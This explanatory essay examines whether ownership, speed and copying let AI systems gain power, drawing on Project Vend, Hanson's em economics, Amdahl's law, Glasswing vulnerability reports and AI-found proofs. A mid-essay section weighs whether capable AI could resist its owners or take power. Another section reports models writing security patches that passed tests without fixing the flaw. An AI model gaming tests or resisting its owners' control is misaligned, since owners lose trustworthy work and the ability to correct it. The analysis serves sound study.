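American law lets software make contracts, but the parties are the people or companies using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

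Courts have taken the same approach to AI. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register a copyright with his machine as the author. It reasoned in part that copyright law assumes an author who can own property. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a discount. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

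Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Companies are legal persons and can own almost anything, but Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only humans on a corporation's board.

Control doesn't require legal ownership. A thief controls stolen money, and an AI system that kept control of an account against its owner's wishes would have some independent power regardless of the law. But an entity that can't own property or sue has to do almost everything in the ordinary economy in someone else's name. If that person withdraws, the entity has no legal claim to anything it earned.

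### Shops run by AI agents

If only a lack of permission kept AI systems from building up resources, they should do well whenever people let them act freely. Small businesses run by AI agents come close to testing this. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

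Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an AI model, whose net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in about a month. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. These were failures of judgement that wider legal rights wouldn't have fixed.

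In the project's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer versions of Claude with better business software mostly stopped having losing weeks, and the project expanded to New York and London. Employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. The improvement is clearer in simulation. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine. Several stronger models have come out since, so the early losses don't show how well a model could run a shop today.

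The shops help to separate two explanations, lack of competence and lack of ownership. In 2025 the model was allowed to make a profit but couldn't, so competence was the limit. Once a model can make a profit, whoever owns the business keeps it. Anthropic kept the shop's takings and could have closed the business at any time.

### Who collects the gains

Much of the case for the ownership view, which attributes AI systems' lack of power to their owners, comes from *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who struggles all day for a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person's power comes from their society's accumulated knowledge, tools and ways of coordinating. How much of it any one person can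 use depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and recognise their rights.

AI systems can read much of accumulated human knowledge, and Grace thinks they will probably be better than people at absorbing it. But people may not give AI systems the rights and positions that turn knowledge into power. A capable newcomer usually gains power by selling work and saving the wages. AI systems generally won't get wages, because they will work without them. Their output goes into the same economy as everyone else's, and the proceeds go to their owners.

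Copying strengthens this argument, as Hanson's work on uploaded minds shows. He set out what happens to wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and at length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls such emulated minds "ems". Suppose an hour of a copy's work sells for $w$ and running the copy for an hour costs $c$. As long as $w$ is greater than $c$, anyone who has the mind and a machine can make a profit of $w - c$ by starting another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes $w$ down, and this continues until

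$$w \approx c.$$

Human wages usually stay above the bare cost of keeping a worker alive, partly because raising and training another worker takes decades. Copying removes that delay. In Hanson's economy, most workers are copies of a small number of very productive people, and they work for little more than the cost of their hardware. Ordinary people can't compete with them for jobs, but those who own land, shares or machines grow rich on the returns.

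Unlike language models, Hanson's ems are people, and many of them earn wages and own things. Their small savings could add up, and they might come to control much of the economy that way. A language model gets no wage, so running a billion copies adds nothing to what the models own. Language models can't gain control in the same way unless someone decides to pay them.

The result also assumes that anyone can get a copy and that hardware is easy to add, and neither assumption fully holds today. A few companies control the best models and can charge more than the cost of running them. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, competition for machines raises $c$, and the owners of the chips collect the increase.

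The debugging task that Epoch AI priced shows who benefits from a model's work. If an hour of debugging is worth $75 to a software company and GPT-5 does it for $5, the gain is $70, and none of it goes to the model. Competition between AI developers would leave most of the gain with the software company or its customers. A developer with no close rival, or a supplier of scarce chips, could raise its price and take more.

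Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the share price at the end of the first day valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn more than what it has earned so far. Claude's work is the main reason the shares are worth anything, but the claim on those earnings belongs to the shareholders, who also own part of Claude.

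Owners on opposite sides of a dispute can all run copies, which cancels out much of the advantage. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as before. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this point central to their case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term plans of their own and people who have AI tools. They picture two rival firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The human-led firm also gets most of the benefit of fast, copied labour.

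This reduces the imbalance between AI systems and people more than the imbalance among people. Someone who can afford a thousand times as many copies still has an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides in a political contest had the same models, the companies supplying the models could decide which positions they would argue for. On the ownership view, if speed and copies do bring dominance in the near future, it may well be the dominance of some people over others.

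### Would ownership hold against more capable systems?

The need for permission may constrain only AI systems that are too weak to act without it or not inclined to. If today's models couldn't keep resources against their owners' wishes under any law, then their weakness is enough to explain why they hold none. Ownership would describe the present arrangement but not explain it, and the arrangement could fail as the models improve. Grace accepts part of this, writing that AI systems might take power in the long run if they grow stronger and nothing else changes.

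The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that Anthropic obeys the US government, but it can't settle whether ownership can restrain a capable system. To learn that, someone would need to observe a system that could resist and had some reason to, and see it fail. As long as there was no conflict between the model and people, a model that could hold power but didn't want to would look exactly like one that couldn't.

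Defenders of the ownership view can reply that institutions already keep power from very capable people. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data that compare men's scores on the army's cognitive test with their later jobs. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. But the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Societies evidently don't give power to whoever scores highest. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a sensible board would follow an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could check, since human chief executives are already hard to judge.

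Part of their explanation is that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with well-defined work. The world is so unpredictable over several years that a much better planner may do only slightly better than a good one. Grace also argues that a system somewhat cleverer than any person shouldn't be expected to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, and adding the mathematician John von Neumann didn't drastically shorten that.

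These are good reasons to doubt that one clever machine would soon run everything, but they are less reassuring about a machine with many copies. The Swedish scores cover a narrow range, since even the most gifted doctor needs colleagues, sleeps at night and has one vote among millions. Institutions rely on these limits. They can dismiss a brilliant employee because others can do the job, and outvote or arrest a brilliant troublemaker because one person is easy to outnumber. A system that could do most human work and run in hundreds of millions of copies would be more like a second society than a gifted individual. Grace makes an exception for this case, accepting that an entity the size of a society might well achieve what a society can.

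People would still have AI systems on their side, as Barak and Edelman say. That might be enough if those systems keep serving their users and people can still switch the others off without serious disruption. Switching them off could become more disruptive even if every system followed its instructions. In June 2026, users of Fable 5 could go back to slightly weaker models for three weeks. A general withdrawal of AI systems would be much harder on a hospital or bank that had handed most of its work to AI and no longer had the staff to take it back.

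## Can speed make up for missing competence?

Vinge (1993) asked in *Technological Singularity* whether a dog's mind, greatly speeded up, would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living", and he evidently thought it would not. If he was right, speed helps today's models only with things they can already do.

To consider whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. One day for the captors would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would almost certainly think of a way out. Vinge calls such fast thinking "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would take a better mind, which he admits is hard to describe. His two kinds correspond roughly to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence. Speed helps the prisoner because a person can already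 plan an escape given enough time. It wouldn't help a dog, which lacks that ability.

### Bostrom's genius dogs

Four years later, in *Genius dogs*, a post to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argued that dogs could do it after all. He starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time, following a table of simple rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, given enough tape and time. A patient person with enough paper could follow the same rules by hand. If brains work by computation, as Bostrom assumes, that person could carry out every step a genius's brain goes through.

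His design uses twenty poodles. Trainers spend a few months teaching them the machine's basic operations, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer. The instructions are on the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. A bored dog will make mistakes, but all twenty are unlikely to get bored at once, so the system follows the majority and gives any dissenting dog a virtual electric shock. The program is either a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius.

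Bostrom's argument works, but most of Vinge's point still holds. The poodles' knowledge as dogs contributes nothing to the result, and any device that pressed the right button for each light would do as well. The intelligence is in the program. Even if the program is short enough for a person to memorise, as Bostrom guessed it might be, the dogs would never have come up with it, so someone else has to write it or get it by scanning a human brain.

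The poodles would also have to be extremely fast. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, as assumed earlier, and the poodles performed one operation a second, they would have to run 10¹⁵ times faster just to think at a human pace. The true number would be higher, because one step of a Turing machine does much less than one arithmetic operation.

*Re* (Hara Ra, 1997), a reply in the same thread, quotes the programmer Hal Finney as arguing that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. Nobody has been able to test this claim, and Bostrom's argument doesn't refute it. An average person could follow a program that led to relativity, perhaps without understanding any of it, but Finney was talking about a person who doesn't have the program.

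The chips that run a language model multiply and add numbers very quickly, but the model's competence is in the weights that training produced. Putting the same weights on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner. Speed can still help somewhat, because a fast system can use the time it saves to reason for longer, check its answer or try again.

### Multiplying competence or replacing it

The multiplier view is easy to write as a formula:

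$$W = N \times s \times c$$

Here $W$ is the useful work done, counted in the number of people who would do as much in the same time. $N$ is the number of copies, $s$ is their speed compared with a person's, and $c$ is the share of the task that lies within the system's competence, from 0 to 1. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed on a job of which they can do 5% are worth

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 0.05 = 500\ \text{people},$$

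all of them working on that 5%. When $c$ is zero, so is $W$, whatever the other two numbers are.

The formula favors AI systems in some ways. It leaves out the fact that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and it counts partial work as useful. Counting partial work is reasonable for translating a pile of documents, where every finished document is worth having, but much less reasonable for designing a bridge, because nobody can use the design until all the parts are done.

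A model in which speed can replace competence looks quite different. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability $p$ each time it tries, a person would need time $t$ for one attempt, and some test shows reliably whether the attempt has worked. The system keeps trying until it succeeds. It needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected time is

$$\frac{t}{s \times p}.$$

If each of a system's attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, a system with half the $p$ but twice the speed will, on average, finish just as soon. When $p$ is 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 459 give a 99% chance. A system a hundred times as fast as a person could make all 459 in the time the person needs for five. Speed doesn't help when $p$ is zero, as in Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed.

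How closely real work resembles this second model depends on three conditions. Someone or something has to recognise success quickly, or checking takes up the time that the fast attempts saved. The attempts also have to differ from one another, because repeating the same mistake doesn't help. Finally, failures have to do little harm. A programmer can run a faulty program hundreds of times on a test machine, but a surgeon can't practise like that on a patient.

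How much speed helps also depends on how often the work gives feedback. Suppose a lock has twenty dials of ten digits each. If it gives no sign until every dial is right, there are 10²⁰ combinations to try, which would take up to about three million years at a million tries a second. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 200 tries are enough. Programming gives frequent feedback, since code that doesn't run or fails a test shows the programmer roughly where to look, but a company's five-year strategy gives very little.

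Natural selection shows that trial and error can replace competence. It has no foresight, yet it produced the human brain. But it needed billions of years, and it could test a new kind of animal only by letting it live or die. Vinge points out that people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster still to bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. But the results are only as reliable as the simulation. An engineer who misunderstands how steel bends could test many bridge designs quickly and still choose one that would collapse.

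Mathematics suits a fast system because a proof can be checked without an experiment. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the economist Mihai Codreanu contrasts a proof, which a program can check against formal rules, with a prediction of what a protein does, which someone has to test in a living system. AI has already solved open problems in mathematics, but Hall finds no comparable acceleration in experimental biology or drug discovery.

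### Amdahl's law

Even a fully competent system has to wait for processes that faster thinking can't speed up, such as cell growth or a delivery from another country. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl is known for showing that the parts of a program that can't use extra processors limit how much those processors can speed up the whole program. The same reasoning applies to any project.

Suppose a project takes time $T$, and a fraction $f$ of that is waiting that nobody can shorten. The remaining work takes $(1-f)T$. If AI does this work $s$ times as fast, the whole project takes

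$$fT + \frac{(1-f)T}{s}.$$

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}$$

If 40% of a project is waiting for experiments, people or deliveries and everything else goes 50 times as fast, then

$$S = \frac{1}{0.4 + \dfrac{0.6}{50}} = \frac{1}{0.412} \approx 2.4.$$

However large $s$ becomes, $S$ can't exceed $1/f$, which is 2.5 in this example.

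| Share spent waiting | Other work 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If 40% of a task is waiting, going from 10 to 1,000 times as fast hardly increases the overall speed-up. Cutting the waiting to 10% would at least double it. Most leading models write only several times faster than a person thinks, so today's systems are near the left of the table, where extra speed still helps if there is little waiting.

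Missing competence slows a project the way waiting does. If AI can do nine tenths of a project and people must do the rest at their usual pace, even a million copies, each a thousand times as fast as a person, couldn't finish the project more than ten times as fast as people alone would. So a delay that looks like waiting for people may come from a gap in what the AI can do.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions to study what AI might do for science. It also models a future in which AI does everything in a research project except the physical work. In that scenario, scientific output rises 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Scientists in the laboratory fields spend about 40% of their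 time on physical tasks.

With that share, Amdahl's law would allow at most a 2.5-fold gain. Anthropic's model measures how much science a fixed budget can pay for, rather than how soon one project finishes, which probably explains why its estimate is higher. With AI's present abilities and widespread use, the model estimates a gain of about 2.0 times in computing and statistics and 1.4 times in chemistry. Nobody has observed gains of the size calculated here.

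### Security flaws and untested ideas

Project Glasswing has produced an unusually visible queue of reported software flaws. Anthropic started the project in April 2026 to let security researchers and software companies use its strongest models to find flaws in important programs. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to the maintainers who look after each program. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared Anthropic's figures over two months.

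| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +1,668 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

New findings came in at about 215 a day, and fixes at about two a week. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November, 4,866 flaws sent to maintainers still had no recorded fix. VulnCheck thinks the number of duplicates is growing partly because of this delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

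The ledger probably makes the queue look worse than it is. Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without adding an entry to the ledger. Anthropic reported in the spring that a Palo Alto Networks release had contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Those companies have paid staff who can change their own code, while open-source maintainers often have neither the time nor the money to deal with a sudden flood of reports.

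Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000, and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic has since let maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided.

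So some of this queue exists because the models aren't yet competent enough to work without maintainers. If maintainers could trust every report, they would have little to sort, and if the models could reliably repair the flaws they found, maintainers would have less to do. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well models repair flaws by having ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated ones. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches succeeded. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

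Trial and error goes wrong when it relies on a weak test, because a patch can pass without fixing the problem. More speed would only produce bad patches sooner. The six flaws were deliberately hard, and stronger models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence about routine repairs or how long the weakness will last.

Scientists report a similar backlog. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026), and respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited people through online panels, so heavy AI users may be overrepresented.

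For someone who works 40 hours a week, saving seven hours means doing the same work in 33, which is about 1.2 times as fast. That gain is tiny compared with how fast models write. If AI did its part of the work ten times as fast as the scientist, a saving of seven hours would mean it had taken over less than a fifth of the scientist's weekly work. Checking AI's output also reduces the benefit. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

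AI can help a laboratory even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows, because having more to choose from lets it test the most promising ones first. But the growing backlog does show that producing ideas faster doesn't by itself produce discoveries at the same rate. Codreanu partly blames a lack of competence, telling Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. Hall quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories can so far manage only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

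*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them complete research tasks faster. But reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, so much of AI's current help goes to work that may not be what delays discovery.

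The share of a project spent waiting can also shrink. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the case that AI can help even where physical experiments are the slowest step, because it can compare far more earlier results with the competing hypotheses than any one researcher could, and so suggest a better next experiment. In the example with 40% waiting, suppose better choices halved the number of experiments needed. The waiting would fall to 20% of the original time, and the overall speed-up would rise from 2.4 to

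$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.012} \approx 4.7.$$

Choosing experiments well takes judgement, though, so this gain depends on competence more than on speed.

### Three imaginary companies

The best argument that these limits leave room for very large gains concerns AI research itself, where most experiments are programs running on chips. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has much less time and fewer people, and AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as humans.

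| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

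AutomatedCorp's fast researchers experience 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The number of chips varies so that every company gets the same total amount of computing, and only the labour differs.

Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp could match the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week in a tenth of a year or less. If cutting the time, the workforce and its quality slows progress that much, they argue, increasing all three should speed it up about as much, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only a little faster has to explain why the two cases differ.

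By Amdahl's law, researchers who are 50 times as fast would speed up the work 20-fold only if waiting made up no more than about 3% of it. But AutomatedCorp's researchers are also better and more numerous. They could spend much longer choosing experiments and designing them to use less computing, so they might learn more from each hour of it. The disagreement is largely about how far good thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

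Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why adding labour might help less than removing it hurts. The plainest is that extra workers get in one another's way. They allow for this by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's workforce but AutomatedCorp 50 times as many people. If the value of a workforce rises as its size to the power 0.7 at the small end and 0.3 at the large end, the two changes come out about equal:

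$$5^{0.7} \approx 3.1 \quad\text{and}\quad 50^{0.3} \approx 3.2$$

They partly accept that people need more than a week to get started on anything, so the comparison might handicap SlowCorp more than intended. They suggest giving it two weeks instead. Differences in staff quality may also affect the two companies unequally. If a few brilliant researchers produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp loses a great deal by having none, while AutomatedCorp gains less from having 200,000.

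A stronger objection, from economics, is that companies may already have hired about as many people as their chips can keep usefully busy, so more labor would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a farm, where a field would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but not much more with a hundred times the water. They doubt that AI research happens to be at such a point, because the computing available to it grew more than ten-million-fold in the roughly 12 years before they wrote, and research kept benefiting from the growth.

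A critic in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest current models, whose number hasn't grown in the same way. The critic doubts that any number of tests on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models. The reply is that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. By a rough estimate, its final training run would use about a thousandth as much computing, which is equivalent to giving up a little over four years of progress on algorithms. A company moving 20 times as fast could make that up in a few months, if it kept up that speed on smaller experiments.

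To defend the symmetry more generally, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only median researchers. The aliens could draw up the same table, and something like NormalCorp would look like science fiction to them, yet we know that the step up to it would help them a lot. Unless there is some special reason to think that gains stop at human speed, the next step should help too. This argument sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks gains stop there, but it can't replace a measurement, because diminishing returns have to begin somewhere and nobody has run a research company at 50 times human speed.

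The 20-fold guess depends on researchers as good as the best humans. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies' ideas are varied enough not to hold them back. They set $c$ to 1 in the multiplier formula before accounting for speed, so their argument challenges pessimism about waiting but does not support the idea that speed can replace competence. AutomatedCorp staffed with 200,000 very fast but mediocre researchers might still make many useful small improvements, particularly where a quick test shows whether a change has worked, but it would have much more trouble deciding what to work on.

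If AI systems that do research reached the level that Greenblatt and Lifland assume, their speed could add competence indirectly, because they would produce better AI models, including better AI researchers. Unlike Bostrom's poodles, which needed someone else to supply their program, a fast company of these AI researchers could write its own.

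## Can more copies make up for missing competence?

Copies of a model can all attempt the same problem, combine their answers by voting or debating, or each take a different part of a job. Repeated attempts can make up for a lot of unreliability if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Voting stops improving the answer after surprisingly few copies, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Dividing a job gets it done sooner, but doesn't help with parts that no copy can do.

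### Many tries at one problem

Suppose each copy solves a problem with probability $p$, and no copy's result affects another's. One copy fails with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ copies fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is 63%. One copy trying a thousand times would have the same chance but would take a thousand times as long.

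| Chance of success per try | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on $p \times N$. A better model that raises $p$ from one in a billion to one in a thousand helps as much as running a million times as many copies of the old one.

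For a language model, $p$ is hardly ever exactly zero, because the model gives almost every possible next token at least a small chance. But $p$ can be too small for extra copies to help. If a proof needs ten separate ideas and a copy has a 1% chance of finding each, its chance of finding all ten in one try is $10^{-20}$. A billion copies making a billion tries each would still have only about a 1% chance of success.

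The odds are much better if something can confirm each idea as soon as a copy finds it, as with the lock whose dials click one by one. The copies can then share that idea and move on to the next. At 459 tries per idea, about 4,600 tries give a 90% chance of completing the proof.

A model's average success rate doesn't show how much running more copies would help. A model that solves 1% of the problems in a test might have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 459 copies would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve the same 1% and never the rest, in which case more copies would add nothing. Most real tests probably fall between the two.

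The formula also assumes that someone can pick out the successful try. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If each copy has a $p = 0.001$ chance of producing a correct answer and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, only 9% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in a million, 99.9% are correct. Running more copies produces more accepted answers, both right and wrong, but doesn't change the percentage that are correct. A useful checker must accept wrong answers much less often than the copies produce right ones, so harder problems need better checkers. Open-source maintainers do this checking by hand when they sort through AI reports of security flaws.

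### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an unusually reliable checker in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whose career project is Lean, told Fortune in July 2026 that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible filler. A human reader may miss such a gap, but Lean rejects the proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one they wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

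With such a checker, people can trust results before they understand them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. Lean had accepted the Unique Games proof and some of the others, but the rest still needed human readers.

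The best-documented large-scale use of copies is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations could break down, meaning that the speed of a smooth flow would grow without limit in a finite time. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once proved, 88 hours after the first agents started, that a breakdown can happen. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

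The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem and sent one another 2.7 million messages. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write that much. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a leading model. The work fitted into four days mainly because so many copies ran in parallel, not because each one wrote quickly.

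Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried. Willison (2026) priced those tokens at $15 million in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

It's much less clear that the proof needed 10,000 agents. They ran on a new model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version partway through. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so they started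 with an important part of the problem solved.

People also organised the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that the equations can break down, and encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. This is similar to the imagined search for ten ideas, in which copies share each confirmed step, except that the agents' intermediate results were not guaranteed to be right.

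The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed breakdowns from an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their construction needed an outside force that wasn't smooth enough to qualify for the prize. The agents had to remove that defect, a much narrower task than finding an approach from scratch.

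OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, but it announced a solution to only one of them, Navier–Stokes. This is only weak evidence that having many agents wasn't enough to solve the others, because OpenAI moved agents off them after the Euler result. A good test would compare 100 agents with 10,000, using the same model and starting material, but OpenAI hasn't reported one.

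A hint can help more than thousands of extra copies. OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had proved a related result about the Euler equations. They had worked with language models for about a year, and progress was slow until a breakthrough on 15 August, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says no one looked at the pair's data. It considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Willison wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists is now enough to make a company spend millions of dollars to find it first.

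Less is known about the role of copies in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. They had shown that if the conjecture is true, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers to answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof by running instances of a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a proof-checking program. The system later improved the result twice.

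PSI doesn't report how many instances it used. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he doesn't know what the research system added to the model. He trusts the proof because of Lean and because human experts have gone through and understood it. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second for three days produces 26 million tokens, or more than a hundred working days of human thought by Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed. A handful of copies could have done a great deal of work in that time, so the result doesn't show that the proof took thousands.

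Other cases suggest that the quality of the model matters. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen describes giving GPT-5.5 a problem he had partly solved in 2016. It made little progress, but about a month later a researcher sent him a proof from OpenAI. OpenAI may also have used far more computing than Yuen did, so this case can't show whether a better model made the difference.

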